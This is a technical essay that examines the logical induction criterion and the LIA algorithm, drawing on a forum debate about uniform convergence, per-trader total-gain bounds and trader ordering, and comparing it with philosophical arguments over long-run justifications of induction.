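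Step 4 is less important than it looks, because many traders do nearly the same thing, so a weakness can close before its trader joins. If one trader has already pushed the price of "1+1=2" above 90 cents, another that buys only below 80 cents has no trade to make, even if it joins a billion days later. But Rob claimed only that one can't tell which weaknesses have closed, and this is still true.

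LIA also didn't have to admit traders one by one. Kosoy pointed out that her own forecasting construction, which also combines a list of gamblers, could include all of them from the first day if their bets were bounded. Their weights would then have to get smaller further down the list. If the hundredth gambler had a weight of 2<sup>−100</sup>, the others could easily outweigh it for a very long time, so there would still be no common date.

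LIA assigns a price of zero to sentences its traders have not reached, so its prices converge pointwise but not uniformly. The combined price of any given sentence and its negation approaches $1, but on every day some pairs are still far from $1.

### What makes Newton's method better

Rob compared Newton's method with testing fractions in an arbitrary order to show why convergence alone is not worth much. Suppose we want the square root of 2, which is a root of x² − 2. Starting from a guess of 1, Newton's method gives 1.5, then 1.41667, then 1.414216, which is correct to within about two millionths. The next step reduces the error to about two trillionths.

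The list of fractions, by contrast, could begin with a trillion fractions greater than 10, and the proof that the method converges would be the same. Rob saw the same weakness in constructions that go through a list of traders. The proof that LIA meets the criterion works for any order of the traders, including one that begins with useless strategies.

The comparison is a good one, but it does not show that uniform convergence is what makes a method good. Newton's method does not converge uniformly here either, since no fixed number of steps is enough for every starting guess. To get within a thousandth of the root, it needs 3 steps from a starting guess of 1, 22 from a million, and 42 from a trillion. People accept this because the number of steps depends on the guess in a known way. For large guesses, doubling the guess adds about one step. The arbitrary list of fractions has no such rule,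 and neither does the criterion. Rob's complaint is therefore stronger as an objection to the missing rate than to the lack of a common date.

### How much one trader can enforce

Sam Eisenstat, who had asked whether averages of logical inductors are logical inductors, replied to Rob in the same thread. Eisenstat agreed that the criterion is pointwise, but considered this "pretty good" and "as much as could actually be asked", because a single efficient trader can do a lot.

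For example, one trader checks the prices of sentences against the prices of their negations. On day *n*, it looks at the first *n*² sentences on some list. If the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to $0.98 or less, it buys one share of each, and if they add up to $1.02 or more, it sells one share of each. When the total is between one and two cents away from $1, it trades part of a share to keep its strategy continuous. None of these trades can lose money in any plausible world, and the trader earns at least two cents whenever the total is off by two cents or more.

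This trader's winnings are finite, so it can find such a gap on only finitely many days. Therefore there is a day *N* such that

$$\big|\,\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_i)+\mathbb{P}_n(\neg\phi_i)-1\,\big|<0.02 \quad\text{for all } n\ge N \text{ and all } i\le n^2.$$

If *N* has passed by day 1,000, the result covers a million sentences at once on that day, and a trillion on day one million. Other traders can search for proofs in many ways, or enforce a growing set of statistical patterns or of constraints on the market's beliefs about itself. Any finite set of these traders has a common date, just as any finite collection of numbers below 1 has a maximum below 1. Eisenstat thought a market that none of them could exploit would have fairly accurate beliefs.

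Finitely many traders can secure infinitely many properties, including uniform results about sets of sentences that grow every day. But the criterion does not determine whether the date *N* is 10 or 10<sup>100</sup>. The set of sentences also grows only polynomially, so on any day almost all sentences are still outside it.

### Why no bound can cover every trader

Eisenstat also argued that it is impossible to meet the stronger requirement that for every ε > 0 there is a day after which no trader can multiply its money by more than 1 + ε. This is because a trader's program can contain truths that are hard to compute.

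Three consecutive digits of pi near position 10<sup>100</sup> have 1,000 possible combinations, and a reasoner that can't compute the digits should price each at about $0.001. One of the infinitely many efficient traders has the correct combination hard-coded. It buys 1,000 shares for $1 and eventually has $1,000. With six digits, another trader could turn $1 into $1 million. The proposed bound would have to cover these traders even though nobody knows which programs they are.

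The example assumes that remote digits of pi are unpredictable. Eisenstat mentioned that self-referential sentences would also work, without this assumption. One way is to take 1,000 sentences, each stating that it will be the cheapest of them on day *n*, with ties going to whichever comes first. Exactly one is true. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor learns to make the prices of such mutually exclusive and exhaustive sentences add up to about $1. For large *n*, the cheapest sentence, which is the true one, therefore costs at most about a tenth of a cent. Each day has a new set of sentences, so a trader with the right answer built in can multiply its money by about 1,000 however late it is.

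Kosoy similarly held that convergence "neither should nor can be uniform". If two patterns are identical for their first million terms, no learner can tell them apart from those terms alone. Kosoy added that people have the same limitation, since they take longer to notice a complex pattern than a simple one.

Alex's proof about uncomputable waiting times can be adapted to show, more generally, that there is no day on which a computable reasoner prices every theorem of arithmetic above 75 cents and every refutable sentence below 25 cents. If there were such a day, a computer could calculate its prices and use them to separate all the theorems from all the refutable sentences, which no program can do. The argument doesn't involve traders.

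### A trader's gain and a reasoner's mistake

Rob's essay treated the traders as representing mistakes, and Eisenstat objected. A trader can profit whenever market prices do not already reflect everything the deductive process will publish, and no limited reasoner can be expected to know all of that in advance.

Suppose 1,000 traders each have $1 to spend and a different combination of the three digits built in. At $0.001 a share, they spend $1,000 in total and get $1,000 back, all of which goes to one trader. Nobody could have identified that trader in advance without knowing the digits. Its gain shows that the reasoner didn't know them either, but the price was still right for a reasoner in that position. By contrast, the trader who buys a sentence and its negation for a combined price below $1 profits in every plausible world. Its gain does show a mistake, since the reasoner could have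 avoided it without learning any more facts.

Many cases lie between these two. If a market keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents, a trader who always sells will get rich and one who always buys will go broke. Their gains and losses cancel out, so a group of traders can break even at an unreasonable price. A better sign of mispricing is that "always sell" is a very short rule that keeps working on new digits. The trader with three digits built in wins once and would need a longer program to win again. But the difference is one of degree, because a trader with a million digits built in could keep winning for a long time. Whether a gain reveals a mistake therefore depends on how large it is compared with how much had to be built into the trader's program.

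This weakens the idea that every profitable trader reveals something the reasoner should fix, but Rob's argument does not require that idea. He asked the reader to choose a set of traders, each for its link to a property worth having. The argument still works for an infinite set chosen this way, such as one trader for each simple pattern that a good reasoner should learn.

### Whether the framework is at fault

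Rob answered that if uniform results are out of reach, this is a failure of the framework. The 2016 paper introduced efficient traders and the goal of not being exploited by them, rather than just proving new theorems about well-established notions, so both are open to criticism. Rob said they were the only things open to criticism, because he accepted that the theorems follow. In his view, if the framework delivers only a property that is too weak and puts the most obvious strengthening out of reach, it approaches the problem at the wrong level of "resolution".

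He conceded that the criterion might be useful as a sanity check, since failing it would be bad. But he worried that it could be the wrong check, because good performance in a short time might require the failures it forbids. He didn't think this was especially likely, and said only work on faster algorithms would settle it. The reasoner that can add, but fails the criterion because it becomes certain of its sums too early, is a small example of this problem.

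The impossibility of uniform convergence does not show that the framework is at fault, because the proof about separating theorems from refutable sentences applies to every computable reasoner, whatever the framework. A better complaint is that the criterion ignores closing dates for all traders, including very simple ones. A reasoner can reasonably be ignorant of a remote digit for 10<sup>100</sup> days, but mispricing "1+1=2" for that long is a serious fault. No impossibility result prevents a standard from treating these two cases differently.

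At least one useful property can hold for every sentence on every day. If LIA searched only among prices that are weighted averages of plausible worlds, the prices of a sentence and its negation would always add up to exactly $1, and the prices would respect everything the deductive process had published. A generalization of Brouwer's theorem guarantees that suitable prices would still exist, and the proof that no efficient trader exploits the market would still work. Traders with built-in truths don't prevent the property from holding, because it requires no knowledge of unpublished facts. The property is relative coherence, discussed earlier as a rival to the criterion, and the modified algorithm would satisfy both. But relative coherence concerns only consistency, so it doesn't make the reasoner learn any faster.

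For learning, the most promising option is to let the guarantee vary from trader to trader in a known way, as the number of steps in Newton's method varies with the starting guess. A reasoner could lose only a little to simple traders, but more to traders with long lists of facts built in. Eisenstat proposed a compromise of this kind, a total-gain bound, which limits how much each trader can ever win but not how long it can keep winning.

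## Limits on how much each trader can win

Eisenstat pointed out in the forum thread that LIA already satisfies a total-gain bound. Garrabrant and colleagues do not state the bound, but it follows in a few lines from two lemmas in their proof that LIA meets the criterion. The bound depends on how LIA combines the traders.

### How LIA combines the traders

LIA has three parts.

1. The *budgeter* takes a trader and a budget of *b* dollars, and keeps the trader from losing more than *b*. Suppose the budget is $10 and the trader has already lost $8 in some plausible world. If its next order could lose another $4 in that world, the budgeter halves the order. From the next day on it cancels all the trader's orders, because without the budgeter the trader would have overspent.
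2. The *trading firm* adds up the orders of all the traders on a list. It runs a copy of each trader with every whole-dollar budget, and multiplies the orders of the *k*th trader's copy with budget *b* by 2<sup>−k−b</sup>. These weights add up to 1. The *k*th trader joins on day *k*, and the firm leaves out anything it would have ordered earlier.
3. The *market maker* runs the price search described earlier, which keeps the firm's total gain below $1.

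The firm runs infinitely many copies of each trader, one for each budget, but the calculation is finite. A budget larger than the most a trader could have lost so far doesn't change that trader's orders, so LIA can handle all such budgets together.

### A ceiling for each trader

A copy with a budget of *b* dollars in effect starts with *b* dollars, which its weight reduces to b × 2<sup>−k−b</sup>. These weighted amounts add up to $2 over all the copies. The market maker keeps the firm's total gain below $1, and no copy can lose more than it started with. So no copy can hold more than $3 of the firm's money.

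Let *V* be the net worth of the *k*th trader's copy with budget *b*, before weighting, and let *F* be the net worth of the whole firm on the same day in the same plausible world. The other copies can lose at most $2 between them, so

$$2^{-(k+b)}\,V-2\;\le\;F\;<\;1,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad V<3\times 2^{k+b}.$$

If the trader's losses always stay below *b* dollars, the budgeter doesn't change its orders, so the ceiling applies to the trader's own total winnings from day *k* on. With *b* = 1, the ceiling is $6,144 for the trader in tenth place and about 7.6 × 10<sup>30</sup> dollars for the trader in hundredth place.

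The ceiling is higher than it needs to be. A trader that never loses as much as $1 also stays within budgets of $2, $3 and so on, and counting all those copies together halves the ceiling for the trader in tenth place to $3,072. The ceiling also rises steeply for traders that take more risk, since a budget of $10 instead of $1 multiplies it by 512.

### From dollars to days

Even a ceiling of 10<sup>30</sup> dollars limits a reasoner's mistakes much more than it seems to, because a trader can raise its stakes and reach the ceiling after fewer mistakes. For example, a trader might buy a sentence and its negation whenever the two together cost at least two cents less than $1. If it always buys one pair and is tenth in LIA's list of traders, LIA could offer it such a gap 307,199 times before it reached its own ceiling.

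Now suppose the trader buys one pair the first time, two the second, four the third, and so on. It never risks anything. After 18 days with a gap, it has won at least $5,242, and a 19th would take it past $10,000. LIA can therefore leave a gap of that size on at most 18 days after the trader joins. In general, the limit is *k* + 8 days.

| Trader's place on the list | Ceiling on its winnings | Most days with a two-cent gap |
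|---|---|---|
| 10 | $6,144 | 18 |
| 20 | about $6.3 million | 28 |
| 100 | about $7.6 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 108 |

Something similar holds for risky bets. Suppose that one in ten remote digits is a 7, and that LIA prices each claim that a particular digit is a 7 at 30 cents. A trader can sell these claims one at a time, wait for each result, and stake the fraction of its money that gives the fastest growth. Its money then grows by about 12% per bet on average. Starting with $1, the trader in tenth place would reach its ceiling after about 75 bets, and the trader in hundredth place after about 610. LIA has to correct the price before then.

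The ceiling does not determine when these mistakes happen. The 18 days could all come in the first month, or the first of them could come after 10<sup>100</sup> days.

In one kind of case, however, the ceiling does give a date, because it also covers gains that a trader never collects. Suppose that the trader in tenth place waits until day 10, and then spends 99 cents on "arithmetic is inconsistent" if the price is a hundredth of a cent or less. It would get at least 9,900 shares. In the plausible worlds where the sentence is true, these would be worth $9,900, which is above the ceiling. So from day 10 on, LIA never prices the sentence that low. (A continuous version of the trader has to start buying at a slightly higher price, but the conclusion is the same.)

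All of this is true of LIA but not of logical inductors in general. The late-starting reasoner also meets the criterion, but it loses nearly 10<sup>100</sup> dollars to a trader who sells it "2+2=5". If the same trader were tenth on LIA's list and kept its risk below $1, it could win at most $6,144 from LIA after joining. A finite record can also show that a reasoner has lost more than such a limit allows, but not that it fails the criterion.

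### Mistake bounds in learning theory

Eisenstat compared the total-gain bound to the mistake-bound model in learning theory, which limits how many mistakes a learner makes but not when it makes them. In the simplest case, a learner answers a series of yes-or-no questions, and one of 1,024 hypotheses gives the right answer every time. The learner can go with the majority of the hypotheses that have not yet been wrong. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses, so the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, however long the series is. If the questions that separate the last few hypotheses come up only after a million years, the learner may not make its last mistake until then.

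For any class of hypotheses, the lowest limit on mistakes that can be guaranteed is the Littlestone dimension. Kosoy (2025) explains in *Ambiguous Online Learning* that if this dimension is finite, the number of mistakes never exceeds it, and if it is infinite, the number of mistakes in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of questions. For a finite class, the dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of hypotheses. LIA's limit of *k* + 8 days has the same form, because a trader's weight halves with each place on the list and each halving allows one more mistake.

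In the thread, Kosoy gave a more general version of the ceiling, based on the forecaster she had constructed in *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy 2017). That paper adapted logical induction to predicting a sequence of observations when one knows only part of the pattern. In a string of 0s and 1s, for instance, every second digit might copy the one before it, while the remaining digits follow no rule. Her forecaster learns to expect the copying without having to predict the rest. The paper's theorem shows only that the forecasts converge, but she obtained an inequality by keeping track of the finite terms in the proof.

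In words, one gives each gambler on the list a weight and each possible budget a weight, with both sets of weights adding up to 1. Some forecaster then guarantees that a gambler who has never been as much as *b* in debt has won no more than

$$\frac{\text{average budget}}{\text{gambler's weight}\;\times\;\text{total weight of budgets above } b}.$$

With LIA's weights, the average budget is $2, so the inequality gives a limit of 2 × 2<sup>k+b</sup>, or $4,096 for the tenth gambler with *b* = 1. This is lower than LIA's $6,144 because Kosoy's forecaster sets exact prices that leave the combined gambler no profit, while LIA's prices are approximate and can cost it up to $1.

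The ceiling in this inequality depends heavily on the weights. The 2017 paper uses weights proportional to 1/k² for the *k*th gambler and 1/b³ for a budget of *b*. These give the hundredth gambler a ceiling of about $134,000, compared with roughly 10<sup>30</sup> dollars under LIA's weights. But because the weights add up to 1, they can't all be large on an infinite list of gamblers. At most a thousand gamblers, for example, can have a weight of one thousandth or more.

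### Who comes first on the list

A trader's position depends on how the list is written. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that a computer can generate the list and that every efficient trader appears on it at least once. A program that does not produce a valid order within its time limit counts as a trader that does nothing, so even a natural list would contain many useless entries, and a list could be designed to begin with any number of them.

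If useless strategies fill the first thousand places on the list, the first useful trader joins on day 1,001, with a ceiling of about 10<sup>302</sup> dollars. If they fill the first 10<sup>100</sup> places, LIA ignores every useful trader for far longer than the universe has existed. LIA meets the criterion in both cases. Rob objected that, without fixing an order, one can only prove results that hold even for lists like these.

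Kosoy replied that simple traders should come first because simple patterns are more likely to matter, which is the usual reasoning behind Occam's razor. She compared this to structural risk minimisation, a method for deciding how complicated a model to fit to data. To fit a curve, for example, one considers straight lines, then quadratics, then cubics, and penalises the more flexible families because they need more data. The method works well when a simple curve is a good approximation, which Kosoy pointed out is a fact about the world, not about the method. In her view, the order of the traders likewise expresses outside information about which patterns to expect.

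Rob thought the comparison supported his side. Structural risk minimisation orders the families by VC dimension, a measure of flexibility that appears in the formula for the error one is trying to reduce. Any other order would still reach the best family eventually, but in practice the order is crucial. Nothing in the criterion gives a similar basis for ordering traders.

Kosoy answered that the VC dimension does not settle the order either. If each family contains the one before it, the VC dimension never decreases from one family to the next, whatever the families are. Any list of hypotheses gives such a sequence if the *n*th family consists of the first *n* hypotheses, so somebody still has to decide which hypotheses go first.

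She seems to be right about this, and the same is true of a Bayesian's prior probabilities. But her point also supports Rob's main claim. Both expect a good version of LIA to perform well because of a good order, and the criterion does not depend on the order. Rob said that if such an algorithm worked, it would be for reasons "above and beyond" satisfying the criterion. The total-gain bound makes this precise, since a trader's weight determines the most it can win, while meeting the criterion requires only that the weight is not zero.

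### Weighting traders by simplicity

Rob wondered whether a computer could order traders by complexity. Kosoy's proposal represents traders as programs with a time limit and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. Many programs may implement the same strategy, and the shortest of them gets the most weight. The computer therefore doesn't need to find the shortest program for each strategy, which is uncomputable in general.

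Changing the weights matters as much as changing the order. There are about a million strings of 20 bits, so a 20-bit program might rank roughly millionth on a list ordered from short to long. With LIA's weights, the ceiling on its winnings would have about 300,000 digits. With a weight of 2<sup>−20</sup>, the ceiling is about $6.3 million. The trader that doubles its stakes would then find two-cent gaps on at most 28 days after joining.

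These weights also work for traders with built-in facts. Each extra digit of pi adds about 3.3 bits to a trader's program, which multiplies its ceiling by ten. If the trader bets on the whole string of digits and the reasoner cannot predict them, the extra digit also multiplies its winnings by about ten. The ceiling is therefore high enough to allow winnings that come from built-in facts rather than from a mistake by the reasoner.

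Real programs are longer than 20 bits. At eight bits per character, a 40-character program has 320 bits and a ceiling of about 10<sup>97</sup> dollars. For the trader that doubles its stakes, however, that ceiling still allows a two-cent gap on at most 328 days, which is a meaningful limit for a reasoner that runs for a few years.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. For Solomonoff's predictor, which weights hypotheses in the same way but without time limits, changing the language makes only a limited difference. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) notes that Marcus Hutter and others have bounded this predictor's errors in any environment whose probabilities a program can compute. In the best-known version, the expected sum of the squared errors is at most about 0.35 times the program's length in bits. Kosoy did not know whether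 logical inductors based on different languages would resemble each other. Time limits complicate the question because a program can also run more slowly once it is translated into another language.

### Stopping the list

Rob's example of a version of LIA that stops admitting traders after some huge number *N* shows how little of this depends on the criterion. Only the first *n* traders affect LIA's prices on day *n*, so the shortened version posts the same prices as the original through day *N*. If *N* is a million, the prices would be identical for more than 2,700 years. The shortened version also keeps the same ceiling for each of the first million traders, because the derivation uses only their weights, and loses only the guarantee against the rest.

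Rob and Kosoy disagreed about how serious that loss is. Rob argued that the theorems in the 2016 paper rely on infinitely many traders, so a finite list keeps only finitely many of the properties they establish and loses "almost all" of them. Kosoy replied that each property needs only its own trader, so it still holds if that trader is on the shortened list.

Both descriptions are accurate, but Kosoy's reply makes the criterion less important for a reasoner that will run for a limited time. If all the useful protection comes from the traders near the top of the list, such a reasoner benefits more from a good short list than from a complete one.

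### Finite-time results since 2017

Kosoy also guessed in the thread that a forecaster like hers would satisfy a bound on its total error that depends partly on the gambler's weight. Appel and Kosoy (2025) proved a result of this kind in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. They consider an agent that repeatedly chooses an action and sees an outcome. Each of its models specifies a range of probabilities for the outcome, and an adversary can choose any probabilities in the true model's range. For instance, a robot might have a precise model of how objects move but only a rough one of what people will do.

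Their estimator imitates a prediction market, an idea they credit partly to logical induction. Each model has a bettor that reliably profits if the model is true and the market's forecasts are far outside its range. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can acquire more than all of the wealth, so the forecasts cannot stay wrong for long. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the total inaccuracy is at most

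$$\ln\!\left(\frac{2\,|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}\right),$$

where |ℋ| is the number of models. Inaccuracy in each round is a squared distance between 0 and 1. With a thousand models and δ = 1%, the total is at most 12.2, whether the agent makes a hundred decisions or a billion. At most 122 of those rounds can therefore have an inaccuracy of 0.1 or more. A million models would raise the total only to 19.1.

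Another bettor profits when the market overestimates the agent's rewards, which limits how optimistic the forecasts can be. Over a million rounds with rewards between 0 and 1, the overestimates total at most about 4,700, an average of less than half a cent per round if the largest reward is $1.

Appel and Kosoy use these forecasts to limit the agent's *regret*, which is how far its rewards fall short of what it could have guaranteed by knowing the true model. In one family of problems, where *Z* numbers describe each model, their regret bound grows with *Z*, while the bound in Kosoy's earlier *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) grew with *Z*². Both bounds grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero at a known rate.

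These guarantees are the kind Rob wanted, but they cover much less than the criterion does. The bound of 12.2 requires a finite list of models that includes a true one, and infinite classes need a different bound that can grow with the number of rounds. Appel and Kosoy also leave computational efficiency aside, so their results do not show how a reasoner with limited computing power should treat unproved theorems.

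A related method needs much less computation. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) is a tutorial on this method, which Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer proposed in 2005. The forecaster chooses its predictions to correct its past mistakes. For a single yes-or-no event, it needs only one price at which a continuous betting strategy neither buys nor sells. It can find this price to within a millionth of a dollar by halving the range of possible prices 20 times. If the strategy would buy at every price, the forecaster sets the price at $1, and if it would sell at every price, at zero. The tutorial derives near-optimal algorithms for calibration and for combining expert advice. LIA's search is much slower because it has to price many related sentences at once.

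Even with unlimited computing power, a learner cannot always guarantee a fixed limit on its mistakes. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy studies hypotheses that only narrow down the answer. The learner names a set of possible answers, and makes a mistake if the set leaves out the actual answer or includes one that the true hypothesis rules out. Suppose there are a thousand questions and a thousand hypotheses, each of which says that the answer to one particular question is always "yes" and leaves the other questions open. An adversary can then force 999 mistakes within a million rounds, whereas the learner would make at most 9 if each hypothesis gave a definite answer to every question.

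Kosoy proved that, depending on the class of hypotheses, the number of mistakes in *N* rounds stays below a constant, grows like √N, or grows in proportion to *N*, up to logarithmic factors. In the √N case, the learner never stops making mistakes, but the share of its answers that are wrong keeps shrinking. A bound on total gain like LIA's would be too strict a standard in that case, but the learner could still meet a limit on its rate of mistakes.

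## The same dispute about long-run justifications of induction

Rob and Kosoy's disagreement has a precedent in the philosophy of science. In the 1930s Hans Reichenbach defended induction, which draws conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones, by arguing that it finds the truth in the long run if anything does. Critics objected that this justification leaves the short run unconstrained. The replies include several ways to strengthen a long-run standard, some of which also work for unexploitability.

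### Reichenbach's straight rule

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can show, without relying on induction, that induction leads to true conclusions. In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, an extract from a 1938 book, Reichenbach accepted this but thought that Hume had demanded too much. A physician may not know whether an operation will save a patient, but has reason enough to operate if nothing else could. Reichenbach claimed that we have the same kind of reason to use induction.

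His "straight rule" estimates a long-run frequency by the observed one. If *m* of the first *n* tosses of a coin are heads, it estimates the long-run frequency of heads as *m/n*. The long-run frequency is by definition the limit of *m/n* as *n* grows, so if the limit exists, the rule converges to it.

The observed frequency may have no limit. If a machine produces one head, then ten tails, a hundred heads, a thousand tails and so on, the frequency of heads keeps swinging between about 9% and 91%. Every rule fails here, including the straight rule, because there is no limit to find. Reichenbach concluded that we have good reason to use induction even though we can't know that it will succeed.

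### Too many rules

Suppose a coin has landed heads 60 times in 100 tosses. The straight rule estimates the limiting frequency of heads as the observed frequency, 0.6. Another rule adds 0.3 to the observed frequency until toss 10<sup>100</sup>, capping the estimate at 1, and adds nothing afterwards. Its current estimate is 0.9. The two rules always agree after toss 10<sup>100</sup>, so the second also converges to the limiting frequency whenever there is one.

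Reichenbach's argument therefore supports both rules equally. One can build a similar rule for any other estimate, so the argument gives no reason to estimate 0.6 after 60 heads in 100 tosses. The late-starting logical inductor is built in the same way.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon pressed this objection in the 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, he and others also complained that people make inductions, and need a justification for them, in the short run. Reichenbach had already conceded that any correction that shrinks to zero leads to the same limit. He considered the choice between such rules "not of a great relevance", because they all agree eventually. He preferred the straight rule because it was simple and carried the "smallest risk". But the simplicity he had in mind is a matter of convenience and has no bearing on truth, according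 to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, so it gives no reason to bet on 0.6 instead of 0.9.

Some corrections even improve on the straight rule. After one toss that lands heads, the straight rule gives an estimate of 100% for the frequency of heads. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, (m + 1)/(n + 2), gives a more sensible two thirds and converges to the same limit.

Salmon wanted to repair Reichenbach's argument. His *On vindicating induction* adds two conditions, one of which is that the estimates for all possible outcomes must add up to 1. The rule that adds 0.3 violates this when applied to both sides of the coin, because it gives 0.9 for heads and 0.7 for tails. A bookie could make a Dutch book against anyone who bet at those odds.

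A more careful version adds 0.3 for heads and subtracts 0.3 for tails, which gives 0.9 and 0.1. Salmon's other condition, linguistic invariance, excludes this version by requiring that estimates not depend on the words used to describe the outcomes. If people swapped the names "heads" and "tails", the rule's estimate for the side originally called "heads" would change from 0.9 to 0.3.

These conditions still allow some bad rules. For example, a rule could predict until toss 10<sup>100</sup> that the coin will always land the way it did on the first toss, and then switch to the straight rule. Its estimates add up to 1, it treats both sides alike, and it converges. Salmon's argument covers only estimates based on the overall observed frequency, so it doesn't apply to this rule. In *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, Salmon later acknowledged that Reichenbach's arguments had not persuaded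 most other philosophers.

Juhl considers adding a requirement of speed, which helps with the rule that adds 0.3. If the true limit is 0.7 or less, that rule never settles to within 0.1 of it earlier than the straight rule does, because dropping the 0.3 moves any estimate that was within 0.1 of the limit back out of that range. When the first 10<sup>100</sup> tosses are representative, it settles far later than the straight rule.

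### Merging of opinions

Bayesians have convergence theorems too. Suppose Ann and Ben watch the same coin. Ann initially considers every long-run frequency equally likely, while Ben is as confident as if he had already seen a million tosses, 90% of them heads. If 60% of the tosses they watch are heads, their probabilities for heads on the next toss are:

| Tosses watched | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
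| 100 | 0.598 | 0.900 |
| 1 million | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| 100 million | 0.600 | 0.603 |

Blackwell and Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962, in the paper that Kosoy cited. Let *P* and *Q* be two people's probabilities for an endless series of observations x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, ..., and suppose that *P* gives a positive probability to every event to which *Q* does. Then, with *Q*-probability 1,

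$$\sup_A \big|P(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)-Q(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\big|\;\to\;0,$$

where *A* ranges over all events, including events about the whole infinite future. This is called merging of opinions. If the condition holds in both directions, as it does for Ann and Ben, both people are certain that they will come to agree.

The theorem puts no limit on how long convergence takes. If Ben started with the confidence of someone who had already seen 10<sup>100</sup> tosses, he would still say about 0.9 after any number of tosses that anyone could watch, and the theorem would still apply to him.

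The certainty is also subjective. In *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, Lin (2022) considers whether all ravens are black when a white one might stay hidden forever. Someone who gives zero probability to all ravens being black, and positive probability to there being a hidden white one, can be certain of converging to the truth. But if all ravens are black, they will never converge to it.

Kosoy compared unexploitability to merging of opinions because she regarded logical induction as a generalization of Bayesian inference. She pointed out that merging is also too weak by itself, but that Bayesian inference has stronger properties.

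One of these stronger properties is easy to derive. Suppose that *P* is a weighted average of many hypotheses, and that the true one, *Q*, has weight *w*. Then after any series of observations,

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\ge\; w\,Q(x_1,\dots,x_n),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(x_1,\dots,x_n)}\;\le\;\frac1w.$$

A bettor who starts with $1, bets at *P*'s odds and always divides the money in proportion to the true chances has exactly Q/P dollars at each point. If the true hypothesis has a weight of one thousandth, this bettor never has more than $1,000. Like LIA's bound, this one limits total gain, and it holds from the first observation. So Kosoy's analogy is good, but the stronger property comes from the weights and doesn't follow from merging alone.

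### Convergence as a minimum

John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1923 that "in the long run we are all dead", and critics have used the line against Reichenbach. Huber replies in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* that convergence is a minimum requirement, like logical consistency. Consistency alone doesn't make beliefs good, since it only guarantees that they are true in some possible world, which may not be ours. But inconsistent beliefs are worse, and Huber thinks estimates that don't converge are likewise worse than those that do.

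Huber also accepts that many rules converge. One of his examples, (m + 5)/n, gives 0.65 after 60 heads in 100 tosses. He concludes only that a person who wants to find limiting frequencies should use the straight rule or another rule that serves this purpose equally well. He doesn't claim that such rules are equally good at predicting the next toss. This makes Reichenbach's conclusion easier to defend, but it leaves the choice between 0.6 and 0.9 open.

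The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Clark Glymour, also replies that a method without guaranteed success in the long run won't succeed in the short run either. This is correct if success means reaching the truth by some date and staying there forever. But people who will stop using a method don't need it to stay there. For example, suppose a rule reports the observed frequency until toss 10<sup>100</sup> and says 0.5 from then on. It usually fails to converge, yet it would serve everyone who will ever live as well as the straight rule would. Unlike inconsistent beliefs, which are defective now, this rule is defective only because it contains an instruction that nobody will reach. The analogy with consistency therefore works best for a method meant to run forever.

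### Counting changes of mind

Kevin Kelly, Oliver Schulte and others offer a more constructive answer in formal learning theory, which they developed from 1960s work by Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold. They study which methods are sure to settle on the right answer to a given question, then choose among those methods using further goals, such as changing one's mind as few times as possible in the worst case.

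The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) illustrates this with a version of Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or those examined before some unknown point are green and all later ones are blue. Each of the three methods below gives the right answer as soon as a blue emerald appears, so each settles on the truth in every case.

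| Method | What it says while it sees only green emeralds | Most changes of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | "All emeralds are green" | 1 |
| Contrary | "Emerald number 10<sup>100</sup> will be the first blue one", then "all emeralds are green" if that one is green | 2 |
| Silent | Nothing until emerald number 10<sup>100</sup>, then "all emeralds are green" | 1 |

(Moving from no opinion to an opinion does not count as a change of mind.)

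Schulte proved that a method that always finds the truth with at most one change of mind can never predict a switch to blue while all the emeralds observed so far are green. Suppose a method does predict one. If the emeralds keep being green, it must eventually change its prediction to "all emeralds are green", or it would never find that truth. A blue emerald may then appear and force a second change. So a requirement about the whole endless series rules out certain predictions after the first emerald.

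The same idea works for a more realistic problem. Particle physicists explain why some reactions never occur by proposing conservation laws, such as the conservation of electric charge. The method that requires the fewest changes of mind is to choose laws that allow every observed reaction and rule out as many others as possible. With *n* known particles, physicists who follow this method change their minds at most *n* times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the laws it selects on current evidence make exactly the same predictions as those in the Standard Model.

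The encyclopedia says that adding the goal of stable belief yields a "complete prescription" for the short run. This is too strong, because the theorem behind it allows a method to withhold judgment, so the silent method meets the condition. The condition rules out some opinions but does not require a method to form one by any particular date. Requiring speed as well would fill this gap. If all emeralds are green, the natural method settles on the truth 10<sup>100</sup> emeralds earlier than the silent one, and it never settles on the truth later.

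The result also depends on which changes of mind count. Konstantin Genin and Kelly propose counting only changes from a truth to a falsehood. The contrary method never makes such a change, so it passes their test. The result depends on background assumptions too. If emeralds could switch colour any finite number of times, there would be no limit on how often a method might have to change its mind.

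### What carries over to unexploitability

Kosoy made the comparison with merging herself. The other parallels are inferences from the philosophers' arguments, which concern coins, emeralds and ravens, not traders.

The objection that there are too many rules applies fully to the logical induction criterion too. But the criterion has one advantage over Reichenbach's standard, which is that the straight rule succeeds only if the relative frequency has a limit, whereas LIA is unexploitable whatever the deductive process outputs.

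The defence of convergence as a minimum requirement is weaker when applied to asymptotic non-exploitability, because the example of the reasoner that can add shows that failing this criterion is not always a defect.

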